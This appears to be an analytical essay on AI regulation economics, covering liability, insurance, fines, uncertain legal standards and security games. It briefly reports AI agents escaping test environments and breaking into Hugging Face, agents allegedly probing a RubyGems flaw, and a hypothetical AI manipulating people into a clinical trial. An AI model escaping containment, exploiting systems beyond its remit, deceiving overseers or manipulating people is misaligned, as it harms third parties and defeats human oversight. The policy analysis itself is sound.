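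In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer that maximises its expected payoff decides whether to release an algorithm to everyone or try it first on a limited group of users. A tax equal to the harm the algorithm causes leads the developer to the socially best choice if it shares the regulator's beliefs about the risk. If the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue, the developer's payoff is higher than society's by the expected harm above that limit. It then releases moderately risky algorithms that it should hold back, and may skip the trial.

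The people who run an AI company would also suffer from a catastrophe, and Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting the developer bear the same harm as one household. The developer then runs trials voluntarily when the risk looks high, but it still releases too much because it counts only its own share of a harm that falls on every household. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of a firm limiting deployment to learn about risks. The example shows that a firm may hold a model back without being forced to, but not whether Anthropic did so for as long as the public would have wanted.

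Optimism can also look like a taste for risk. If a developer with unlimited assets believes the chance of the accident is 0.5%, it expects to pay 5 and releases the model. A regulator who puts the chance at 5% could easily conclude that the developer is risk-seeking.

### Owners, founders and managers

Limited liability describes the owners' position as a group, but individual owners and managers have very different amounts at stake. In the example, the unsafe release raises the value of the firm's shares by 10% with 95% probability and otherwise makes them worthless. A person with utility ln w favours the release if less than about three quarters of their wealth is in the firm. A diversified shareholder with 1% of their wealth in the firm would therefore favour it, as would someone with half, but a founder with 90% would oppose it.

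A concentrated holding therefore makes a founder somewhat more cautious, which partly makes up for the caution that liability fails to create. It is a poor substitute, because the founder stands to lose only the firm, worth 100, while the harm is 1,000. The added caution also disappears when the founder sells shares to diversify, even if the founder's preferences and the model's dangers stay the same.

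Managers' jobs depend on the firm, so they may be more cautious than diversified shareholders would like. Shareholders can respond by changing managers' pay, for example by adding a bonus for launching on time, which gives managers part of the gain and none of the loss. A regulator therefore cannot count on managers remaining cautious.

Owners' incentives get worse as a firm approaches failure. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 95, so its owners have 5. They can take a gamble that leaves the assets at 130 or 60 with equal probability. The gamble loses 5 on average, but it raises the owners' expected stake from 5 to 17.5 because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. If the debts were 20, the same gamble would lower the owners' expected stake from 80 to 75, and risk-neutral owners would refuse it.

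The same arithmetic applies to fines. The risk-neutral developer in the running example was indifferent at a fine of 20 and p = 0.5, but it violates if it has only 5 left, because the regulator can take at most 15 from it. A heavy fine that leaves a firm barely solvent could therefore make its next violation more likely. A firm whose wealth keeps falling may first become cautious, to avoid the cost of emergency finance, and then start to gamble, even though its risk preferences haven't changed. Developers that have fallen behind in a race can have similar reasons to take risks.

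### Liability rules, assets and insurance

To compare remedies, suppose the firm worth 100 can pay 5 for tests that cut the chance of the accident from 5% to 1%. For society, an untested release is worth −40 (a gain of 10 minus expected harm of 50) and a tested one is worth −5 (a gain of 10 minus 5 for the tests and expected harm of 10), so not releasing is best. The table shows the choices of three firms that differ only in their utility functions. The risk-averse firm has utility √w because a firm with utility ln w would refuse any chance of ruin.

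| Rule | √w (risk-averse) | w (risk-neutral) | w² (risk-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | tests, then releases | releases untested | releases untested |
| Negligence | tests, then releases | tests, then releases | releases untested |
| Strict liability, minimum assets of 500 | does not release | does not release | tests, then releases |
| Strict liability, compulsory full insurance | does not release | does not release | does not release |
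| Strict liability, extra damages, two near misses per catastrophe | does not release | tests, then releases | tests, then releases |
| Strict liability, extra damages, ten near misses per catastrophe | does not release | does not release | does not release |

Under strict liability the firm pays for any harm it causes, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means running the tests. Negligence gives the risk-neutral firm a stronger incentive to run them, because doing so frees it from all liability and leaves it with 105 for certain. Under strict liability the tests only reduce its chance of ruin, which is worth less than 5 to it.

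In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil nevertheless argues for strict liability. His main objection to negligence is that nobody knows what reasonable care for advanced AI consists of, so a firm could follow every established practice and still release something dangerous. He adds that after a car accident, a negligence court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on others. In the table, this means that under negligence even the careful firms make a release that society would be better off without. Weil would combine strict liability with insurance requirements and extra damages, and the first row shows why strict liability alone is not enough. Courts may also be slow to adopt strict liability for AI. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they are generally hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities to which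 it applies, such as storing explosives in populated areas.

**Minimum asset requirements** give the firm more to lose, but the amount needed depends heavily on its attitude to risk. Under strict liability, the risk-averse firm starts testing once it has assets of 53 and gives up the release at 246. The corresponding figures are 114 and 495 for the risk-neutral firm, and 235 and 992 for the risk-seeking firm. A regulator that assumes risk neutrality and requires 500 would therefore keep out many small, cautious developers that would have behaved well with half as much, while a large risk-seeking developer would meet the requirement and still release the model. The requirement also has to cover the whole corporate group, or a rich parent company could release the model through a subsidiary that holds only the minimum.

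**Compulsory insurance** replaces the gamble with a sure cost. If an insurer covers the full harm of 1,000 and charges what it expects to pay, the premium is 50 for an untested release and 10 for a tested one. The firm ends with 60 if it releases without testing, 95 if it tests first and 100 if it doesn't release. These amounts are certain, so all three firms make the same choice. A firm's optimism no longer affects that choice either, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. The insurance has to be compulsory because a risk-neutral firm would never pay 50 to avoid an expected loss of 5.5.

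This result assumes that the insurer can see whether the firm ran the tests. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm gains nothing by testing, a problem economists call moral hazard. A deductible helps only a little, because it cannot exceed what the firm owns, so the incentive is no stronger than it was without insurance. But Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, restates Ehrlich and Becker's finding that insurance and self-protection can be complements, meaning that an agent with insurance does more to prevent accidents. This can happen when better prevention earns a lower premium. To set premiums this way, insurers must be able to evaluate AI models, which Weil says will probably require advances in the science of testing them.

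Insurers may also be unwilling to sell the cover, and a government that required it anyway would in effect ban the activity. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, an article from 1987, describes a discouraging precedent, the collapse of the American market for pollution liability insurance. By then, plans to make producers of hazardous waste prove that they could pay for the damage had failed.

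*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear operators' liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. It suggests that a similar limit could reward AI developers that adopt strict safety practices. It also cites research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged nuclear operators by how well they governed risk overall, not just by whether they met the minimum rules.

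Weil replies that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. The example supports him. If the law capped both liability and insurance at 200, the premium would be 10 for an untested release and 2 for a tested one. Every firm would then test and release, ending with 103, although society would still prefer no release. A cap at the insurers' capacity gives developers good reasons to take ordinary precautions, but developers and insurers would both ignore any harm above the cap. Removing the legal cap would not enable insurers to pay for the largest catastrophes, because their assets are also limited.

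### Near misses and testing before release

Weil proposes addressing harms that no insurance policy could cover by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his hypothetical example, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The victims could sue for their injuries, and the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the system's behaviour had revealed.

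If there are n near misses for every catastrophe, adding 1/n of the catastrophic harm to the damages for each near miss makes the expected payment equal to the expected harm. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the extra damages in the example are 100, which the firm can pay, and all three firms decline the release. With two, the extra damages would have to be 500. That is more than the firm has, so the court can't collect it all, and the risk-neutral and risk-seeking firms test the model and release it. Weil argues that a thousand near misses per catastrophe would let punitive damages deal with harms up to a thousand times the maximum insurable amount, but that ten would probably be too few for the most extreme risks.

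Near-miss damages replace an enormous penalty that the firm could never pay with smaller, more likely ones. Becker's theorem implies that this suits risk-seeking firms, which respond more to the likelihood of a penalty than to its size. A risk-averse firm that can pay may be deterred too much, because it adds a risk premium to damages that already equal the expected harm.

The proposal's weak point is that the court must estimate both the size of a catastrophe that did not happen and the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe. A tenfold error in that ratio means a tenfold error in the damages. Developers would also have a reason to present every near miss as an ordinary fault. Victims can report their own injuries, but the developer is usually the first to know whether the model was deceiving its operators.

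A regulator that controls the release directly does not have to rely on the developer's own valuation of the gamble. In the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, the regulator first decides whether the developer may release the algorithm to everyone or only to a limited number of test users. After seeing the results, it either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

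They compare a limit on the number of test users with taxes. A tax on realised harm fails if developers are more optimistic than the regulator, because they expect to pay too little. A tax on expected harm would have to be adjusted for each developer's beliefs, and developers could lower their bill by pretending to be pessimistic. Even if everyone has the same beliefs, limited liability causes another problem with this tax. Once the tax has taken all of a developer's revenue, adding more test users costs the developer almost nothing, so the developer exposes too many people to the trial. A limit on the number of users avoids all these problems.

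The developers in these models are risk-neutral, but the argument also applies to developers with other attitudes to risk. A limit of 10,000 test users binds any developer that wants more, whether because it is optimistic, judgment-proof or risk-seeking. A developer cautious enough to want fewer can stay below the limit. Attitude to risk affects compliance only if the developer can break the limit secretly, because it then risks being detected and fined.

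The drawback of direct control is that the regulator needs to know more. Weil believes that developers can judge much better than officials which precautions are worthwhile, and that liability gives them a reason to use what they know. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies may capture a regulator and that its rules may lag behind the technology. They would still choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, largely because harms can exceed a company's assets, but they recommend keeping liability as a supplement. Weil also accepts that an approval system may be needed as a backstop if warning shots are rare, which narrows the disagreement.

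A trial is also useful only if the developer can act on the result. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, if nobody can reverse a release, the regulator has one decision, whether to allow it based on the information available at the start. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, comes close to this case because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

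## Unclear rules and unpredictable enforcement

Most of the models so far left out governance uncertainty. Whether a developer's attitude to risk matters under such uncertainty depends on what the developer is unsure about.

### Doubt about the odds of punishment

The European Union's AI Act shows how hard the probability of punishment, p, can be to estimate. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

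The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information in late August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that investigations were also possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and some are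 not ready. Estonia, for example, still has to set up its supervision (ERR News, *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*).

Suppose a developer in this position thinks p is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. If it maximizes expected utility, this uncertainty about p doesn't affect its decision. The expected utility of violating is linear in p, so averaging it over the two possible values gives the same result as using their average, 0.5. With a gain of 10 and a fine of 20, the certainty equivalent is still 99.5 for the developer with utility ln w and 100.5 for the one with utility w². Snow and Warren make this point about taxpayers who don't know how likely an audit is in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*.

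Doubt about whether a rule covers the developer works the same way if the developer can only comply or violate. A 50% chance that the rule applies halves p.

However, this result assumes that the fine is independent of p. A strict regulator may both inspect more and fine more. If p = 0.7 comes with a fine of 30 and p = 0.3 with a fine of 10, the averages are still 0.5 and 20, but the expected penalty is 12 rather than the 10 given by multiplying the averages. A risk-neutral developer then complies, whereas it would be indifferent at 10.

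The result also assumes a single decision. Suppose the developer can commit a violation in each of two successive years, and p is unknown to it but the same in both. The first violation breaks even on average. If the regulator misses it, the developer lowers its estimate of p to 0.42, and a second violation then gains 1.6 on average. If the regulator catches it, the developer raises its estimate to 0.58 and stops. The developer expects a 0.5 chance of being missed and going on to gain that 1.6, so the first violation is worth 0.8 on average, and a risk-neutral developer commits it. If the developer had known that p was 0.5, it would have been indifferent.

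### Doubt about the fine

Uncertainty about the size of the fine matters even for a single decision. In the running example, with p = 0.5, if the fine is equally likely to be 0 or 40 instead of fixed at 20, the average penalty stays the same.

| Utility | Certainty equivalent of violating, fine of 20 | Certainty equivalent of violating, fine of 0 or 40 |
|---|---|---|
| ln w | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| w | 100 | 100 |
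| w² | 100.5 | 101.5 |

This uncertainty makes violation less attractive to the risk-averse developer and more attractive to the risk-seeking one. A violator fined 0 is in the same position as one that was never caught, so the gamble is the same as a known fine of 40 with p = 0.25. An unpredictable fine therefore has the same effect as a rarer, heavier one, and Becker's theorem about certainty and severity applies directly.

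If a regulator published a precise schedule of fines without changing the average fine, it would deter risk-averse developers less and risk-seeking ones more.

Unpredictable fines deter even a risk-neutral developer less when the fine could exceed everything the firm owns. Suppose a violator who is caught is fined 200 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The average fine is again 20, but a violator with 110 can pay only 110, so it expects to pay 11 if caught. With p = 0.5, the expected payment is 5.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the risk-neutral developer violates.

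### Doubt about the legal standard

Sometimes a developer knows that a rule applies but not how strict it is. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applied were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Until the guidelines were final, a developer whose image generator had imperfect filters had to decide without them how good the filters should be.

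Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that this kind of doubt changes what even risk-neutral firms do. In their model, applied here to a developer, the developer chooses a level of risk x. Leaving more risk saves it money, B(x), but causes expected harm L(x) to others. The law permits risk up to some limit, and a developer above the limit pays for the full harm. Let H(x) be the probability that a court will decide that x is over the limit. The developer's expected payoff is then

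B(x) − H(x)·L(x)

The best level for society, x*, is the one at which a little more risk would save the developer exactly as much as it would cost everyone else. To see whether the developer stops there, take the slope of its payoff at x*:

[1 − H(x*)]·L′(x*) − H′(x*)·L(x*)

A positive slope means that the developer gains by taking more risk than is best, which is under-compliance. A negative slope means over-compliance.

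The term on the left arises because the developer pays nothing with probability 1 − H, so it ignores part of the harm that extra risk would cause. The term on the right works in the opposite direction. Taking less risk reduces the developer's chance of having to pay at all, and since it would pay for the whole harm, it may cut the risk further than is worthwhile. Earlier models of deterrence usually missed this second effect because they assumed the chance of punishment depended only on the amount of policing, not on how bad the offence was.

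For example, let an accident cost other people 100, so that each percentage point of risk causes expected harm of 1. If leaving a risk of x% saves the developer 2x − x²/20, the best level is 10%. Suppose every limit within the given range is equally likely. A risk-neutral developer chooses these levels:

| Legal limit on risk | Risk chosen if a violator always pays | Risk chosen if a violator pays half the time |
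|---|---|---|
| 10%, known | 10% | 10% |
| 8% to 12% | 8% | 8.6% |
| 5% to 15% | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| 0% to 20% | 10% | 13.3% |

A little doubt about the limit leads developers to over-comply, because a small reduction in risk makes them much less likely to have to pay. Greater doubt weakens this effect, and developers under-comply if violators often escape punishment. Compliance is distorted even though the limit is correct on average in every row of the table, so unbiased errors by courts don't cancel out.

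The standard advice in law and economics is to divide the harm by the probability of punishment. If the legal limit on risk is somewhere between 5% and 15% and violators always pay, a court would find against a developer at the best level, 10%, half the time. The advice would therefore double the damages. The developer would then cut the risk to 6%, which is even further below the best level than without the doubling. The correct multiplier is two thirds. Doubling would be right if violators paid only for the harm above the legal limit, because that rule removes the incentive to over-comply. Under that rule, damages that weren't doubled would lead the developer to leave a risk of 12.5%.

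Calfee and Craswell add that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply. Their proof counts the utility of the savings and the disutility of the damages separately, so it doesn't account for money spent on care leaving the developer poorer when it has to pay. Without that simplification, extra care is a form of self-protection, and greater risk aversion reliably increases it only if the loss is unlikely enough. In the example, the loss is unlikely. When the limit lies between 5% and 15% and a violator always pays, a risk-neutral developer chooses 8.3%. If the developer has wealth of 100 and pays the 100 only when an accident happens, it chooses 5.3% with utility ln w and 10.5% with utility w². The differences are large because one accident could take most of what the developer owns.

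Uncertain limits also hurt the developer itself, even though it is risk-neutral. Its payoff is 15 with a known limit of 10%, but at most 10.4 when the limit could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. It would prefer a known limit as strict as 6.2% to this uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use similar reasoning to explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. A firm gains nothing by far exceeding the law's demands, but falling short is expensive. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they find this harm where enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to provoke a response. An AI company that asks for legal certainty may therefore be risk-neutral.

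### Disputed reporting duties

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, agents built on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The duty to report such events is an uncertain standard.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before providers have to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on an incident in May at RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the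 agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the further question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

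American state laws leave similar doubts. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine statutes from California, New York and Illinois that define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that this happen outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and that it show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack might meet each condition but doubt that it meets all three. They point out that a regulator often can't tell whether the conditions hold without the report.

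If a developer deciding whether to report an incident thinks there is a 50% chance that the duty applies and a 40% chance that the regulator would learn of an unreported incident and act, its p is 0.2. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that don't, so a risk-neutral developer could easily decide to stay silent. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. This is plausible, but it would not show that the company is risk-seeking, because OpenAI may have judged the RubyGems incident to be minor.

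The chance of discovery also depends on outsiders. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A higher fine for silence has little effect on a company that does not know it has something to report, and could even discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem. If a duty to report depends on a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a developer can avoid the duty by assessing less.

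### Unknown odds and ambiguity aversion

Under expected utility, a developer treats an unknown p as if it were the average of the possible values. Many people instead prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Snow and Warren model it by letting the taxpayer distort the odds. Let π stand for each value that the probability of an audit might have, with average p. The taxpayer doesn't average π itself but a function φ(π), and makes its decision with the result:

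perceived probability = average of φ(π)

The function is set so that φ(p) = p, which means the taxpayer perceives known odds correctly. If φ is convex, high values of π count for more and the perceived probability is above p, so the taxpayer is ambiguity-averse. If φ is linear, the taxpayer is ambiguity-neutral and behaves as expected utility theory predicts. If φ is concave, the perceived probability is below p and the taxpayer is ambiguity-loving.

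In a simple special case, the developer acts as if the probability of being fined were p + k·s, where p and s are the mean and standard deviation of the uncertain probability π, and k measures ambiguity aversion. Suppose π is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, so p is 0.5 and s is 0.2. Suppose also that a violation gains the developer 10 and the fine is 20. A risk-neutral developer with k = 0.5 acts as if the probability were 0.6. Its perceived expected penalty is 12, which exceeds the gain, so it complies. With k = −0.5, it acts as if the probability were 0.4, which lowers the perceived expected penalty to 8, so it violates.

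The model also covers partial compliance. The developer from the tax-evasion model, with utility ln w, skipped tests worth 5 out of 10 when p was 0.475. If doubt about p has a standard deviation of 0.02, the developer skips tests worth 3 when k = 0.5 and tests worth 7 when k = −0.5.

Attitudes to ambiguity and to risk are separate in this model, since k can be positive, zero or negative whatever the shape of the utility function. The risk-neutral developer that complies because of ambiguity looks risk-averse to anyone who assumes that it knows p. But its caution disappears once the regulator publishes reliable inspection figures, whereas a risk-averse developer stays cautious.

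### Deliberately vague enforcement

If potential offenders dislike ambiguity, a government can deter them more cheaply by making enforcement unpredictable. In *Any-Where Any-Time*, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko argues for this approach to policing, because hiring more officers is expensive. In the example, a regulator facing developers with k = 0.5 could lower the average p from 0.5 to 0.4, and so carry out a fifth fewer inspections, without losing any deterrence, as long as the spread stayed the same. According to Snow and Warren, the American tax authority already chooses some returns at random and others by a secret formula, and it has testified that both the randomness and the secrecy improve compliance.

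Snow and Warren are sceptical of the policy. Experiments find that some people are averse to ambiguity, some are neutral and some like it, and the authority cannot tell which taxpayer is which. Vagueness has no effect on the neutral ones and encourages those who like ambiguity to evade more. A developer with k = −0.5 would need an average p of 0.6 to comply. Ambiguity-loving developers may be rare, but an AI regulator supervises only a handful of leading developers, so even one could matter a great deal.

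Vagueness is also hard to maintain, because developers watch what happens to one another and learn something about p from each case. Unknown odds can even encourage a developer to break a rule to find out how strictly the regulator enforces it, as the earlier example with two violations shows.

A better argument for secrecy doesn't depend on attitudes to ambiguity. A developer that knows exactly which questions a regulator will ask its model can train the model to pass the test without making it safer. Keeping the questions secret makes the test more informative, which helps against risk-neutral developers too.

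The main objection in principle comes from the rule of law, the idea that people should be able to know in advance what the law requires and plan accordingly. A government that keeps a duty vague to frighten people into obeying denies them that knowledge. Vagueness also gives officials more discretion over whom to punish, which is worrying when the companies have powerful friends and rivals. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

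The objection is strong against vague duties but much weaker against unannounced inspections. A developer that understands its duties can avoid punishment by fulfilling them, even if it doesn't know when inspectors will come. A regulator could therefore publish clear duties and its policy on fines but keep inspection dates and test content secret. An independent reviewer should still be able to check afterwards whether the inspections were fair.

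### Waiting for the rules to settle

When rules are uncertain, firms often postpone investments. Even a risk-neutral firm has reason to wait if it can't undo the investment and expects to learn more soon, so postponing doesn't show that a firm is risk-averse.

Suppose a developer of hiring software can build a compliance system at an unrecoverable cost of 10. A proposed rule has an even chance of taking effect. If it does, the system is worth 24 because it lets the developer keep selling its product. Otherwise the system is worth nothing. Building now gains 0.5 × 24 − 10 = 2 on average. If the developer waits for the legislature to decide, it will build only if it needs to, but starting late will then cost it 4 in lost sales. Waiting gains 0.5 × (24 − 4 − 10) = 5 on average, so a risk-neutral developer waits. Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for the advantage of keeping the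 choice open.

If the system were certain to be worth 12, which is its average value in the uncertain case, the developer would build it at once. More uncertainty therefore leads to more delay, even when the developer isn't averse to risk.

| Utility (wealth 100) | Certainty equivalent of building now | Certainty equivalent of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| ln w | 101.3 | 104.9 |
| w | 102 | 105 |
| w² | 102.7 | 105.1 |

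All three developers wait, so an observer can't infer their attitude to risk from the delay. If a developer could recover the cost or had no news to wait for, it would build now if it were risk-neutral and hold back only if it were quite risk-averse, so a refusal to invest would be better evidence. The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, which is also irreversible.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up their authorities. Developers that had put off compliance work saved money, whether they had waited out of risk aversion or because they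 had calculated that waiting would cost less. The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. Developers therefore have less reason to wait for the timetable to change again, although they may still want to see the standards before they build.

The Act also gives some developers a reason to launch early. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally fall under it only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer can therefore avoid the duties for a time by launching before those dates, and a risk-neutral one will do so if the savings exceed the cost of rushing.

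Voluntary commitments let a company act now and change course later. In September 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to step up their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination, Euractiv reported. OpenAI also announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Dropping such a commitment usually has milder consequences than breaking a law, so a risk-neutral company may prefer to make promises now and postpone the expensive, irreversible work until it knows which rules will bind it.

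## Models of attackers who are not risk-neutral

In a security game, a defender has too few guards or inspectors to protect every target, so it protects each one with some probability. An attacker studies those probabilities and then picks a target. A regulator uses the same idea when it publishes its inspection policy but keeps the dates secret. The attacker could be a thief who wants an AI developer's model, or a developer deciding which of its safety tests to skip. The attacker's attitude to risk affects whether it attacks and, if there are several targets, which one it chooses.

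### The game and its standard solution

Suppose the defender has m guards and more than m targets. It chooses a probability cᵢ of protecting each target i, and these probabilities can add up to at most m. The attacker watches for long enough to learn the probabilities, but it doesn't know where the guards will be on a given day. An attack on target i is then worth, on average,

cᵢ·(payoff if the target is protected) + (1 − cᵢ)·(payoff if it is not)

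Each side has its own payoffs in this formula. An attack on a protected target fails, which is better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

For each target, the defender works out which plan gives it the highest average payoff while making that target the attacker's best choice. It then compares these plans and adopts the one with the highest average payoff. Researchers call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. "Strong" means that if several targets are equally good for the attacker, it picks the one the defender would prefer. This assumption favors the defender, but the defender can usually make it hold by moving a tiny amount of protection.

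Yin, Jain and colleagues (2011), in *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, list the Los Angeles airport police, the US air marshals and the Transportation Security Administration among the users of such games. (The "risk-averse" in their title describes a defender that allows for its guards' mistakes and for attackers who misjudge the odds, not an attacker that dislikes risk.)

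In these solutions, the attacker normally finds two or more targets equally attractive. If it strictly preferred one, the defender could usually do better by moving some protection there until another target became equally attractive. By creating these ties, the defender's plan creates the conditions in which attitude to risk can decide the attacker's choice, whereas with fines it affected an agent's decision only if the fine and the odds fell within a narrow band.

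### A small example with a large loss

Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, show how badly the standard plan can perform. In their example, one guard must protect two targets, A and B.

| Target | Defender's payoff if the attack fails | Defender's payoff if it succeeds | Attacker's payoff if it fails | Attacker's payoff if it succeeds |
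|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | x | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The number x can be very low. Target A might be a hospital's patient records, which are worth little to a thief but essential to the hospital.

The standard plan protects A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. For a risk-neutral attacker, attacking A is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 and attacking B is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The attacker is indifferent, so the standard solution assumes it attacks B, which leaves the defender with 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

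Suppose an attack on target A has a 60% chance of winning 1, an attack on target B has a 40% chance of winning 2, and the attacker loses 1 if either attack fails. A risk-neutral attacker is indifferent because the expected payoffs are equal, but a risk-averse attacker chooses A because it is less risky. The defender's expected payoff is then 0.4 + 0.6x, where x is the defender's payoff if the attack on A succeeds. This is −5.6 if x is −10 and −59.6 if x is −100, and the loss grows without limit as x falls. The defender could have guaranteed −1 by always guarding A and leaving B open.

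A risk-seeking attacker picks B, so the standard plan works as intended against it. A defender that knew the attacker was risk-seeking could do slightly better. For example, an attacker with wealth 2 and utility w² still chooses B when the guard protects B with probability 0.65, and the defender gets 0.3.

Risk-seeking attackers may be the greater worry for an AI developer, because the asset worth most to a thief, such as the weights of the developer's best model, is often also the most harmful one to lose. Suppose the defender loses 10 if an attack on B succeeds but only 1 if an attack on A succeeds. The standard plan still protects A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, but it now relies on the attacker choosing A, which gives the defender an expected payoff of −0.2. A risk-seeking attacker chooses B, which lowers the defender's expected payoff to −3.4.

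Analysts often base the payoffs in a game on what a target is worth, such as its market price, which doesn't show how an attacker feels about gambling for it. If the payoffs were utilities, as one could argue they are meant to be, they would already include the attacker's attitude to risk, and the standard plan would be right for every attacker.

### Planning for an unknown attitude

A defender rarely knows how risk-averse its attacker is. Qian and colleagues therefore look for the plan that does best in the worst case, where the attacker may have any increasing, concave utility function. This includes risk-neutral attackers. They also assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

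In the original example, if x is −1 or lower, this robust plan protects each target half the time. An attack is then equally likely to succeed at either target, and B has the larger prize, so every attacker prefers B whatever its attitude to risk. If the defender protected A any less, a sufficiently risk-averse attacker would switch to A. The table gives the defender's average payoff when x is −10.

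| Plan | Protection of A and B | Risk-neutral attacker | Risk-averse attacker | Risk-seeking attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | −5.6 | 0.2 |
| Robust | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0.85, 0.15 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The maximin plan minimizes the harm from the worst possible attack, whether or not any attacker would want to carry it out. It wastes protection on A, which no attacker would choose once the guard is there half the time.

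The robust plan gives up 0.2 against a risk-neutral attacker to cover the most extreme risk aversion. A defender that could rule out the extremes would give up less. If the attacker has utility ln w and wealth 100, protecting A with probability 0.4012 instead of 0.4 is enough to make it attack B, and the defender loses only about 0.002. If the attacker's wealth is 2, so that a failed attack takes half of what it owns, the defender has to raise the protection of A to 0.442. The large loss in the example therefore comes from leaving the attacker exactly indifferent, and a small safety margin removes it when the stakes are small relative to the attacker's wealth.

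The robust plan is harder to calculate for a larger game, because there are infinitely many concave utility functions. However, only their values at the game's payoffs matter. A list of such values fits some increasing, concave function if the slopes between neighbouring points are positive and never rise. A computer can therefore check quickly whether any risk-averse attacker would choose a given target.

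The same utility function has to apply to every target. An older method ignores this constraint and lets each of the attacker's payoffs vary separately within an interval. Suppose one target offers a gain of 2 or a loss of 1, another offers a gain of 1 or a loss of 2, and guards protect each target half the time. Every attacker prefers the first target because its gain is larger and its loss is smaller, but if each payoff can vary by 1, a defender using the older method would plan for attacks on both.

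Qian and colleagues' algorithm, called BeRRA, finds the fewest guards that can guarantee a given payoff and then searches for the highest payoff that the available guards can guarantee:

1. Choose a payoff r, and give each target just enough protection that an attack there would leave the defender with at least r.
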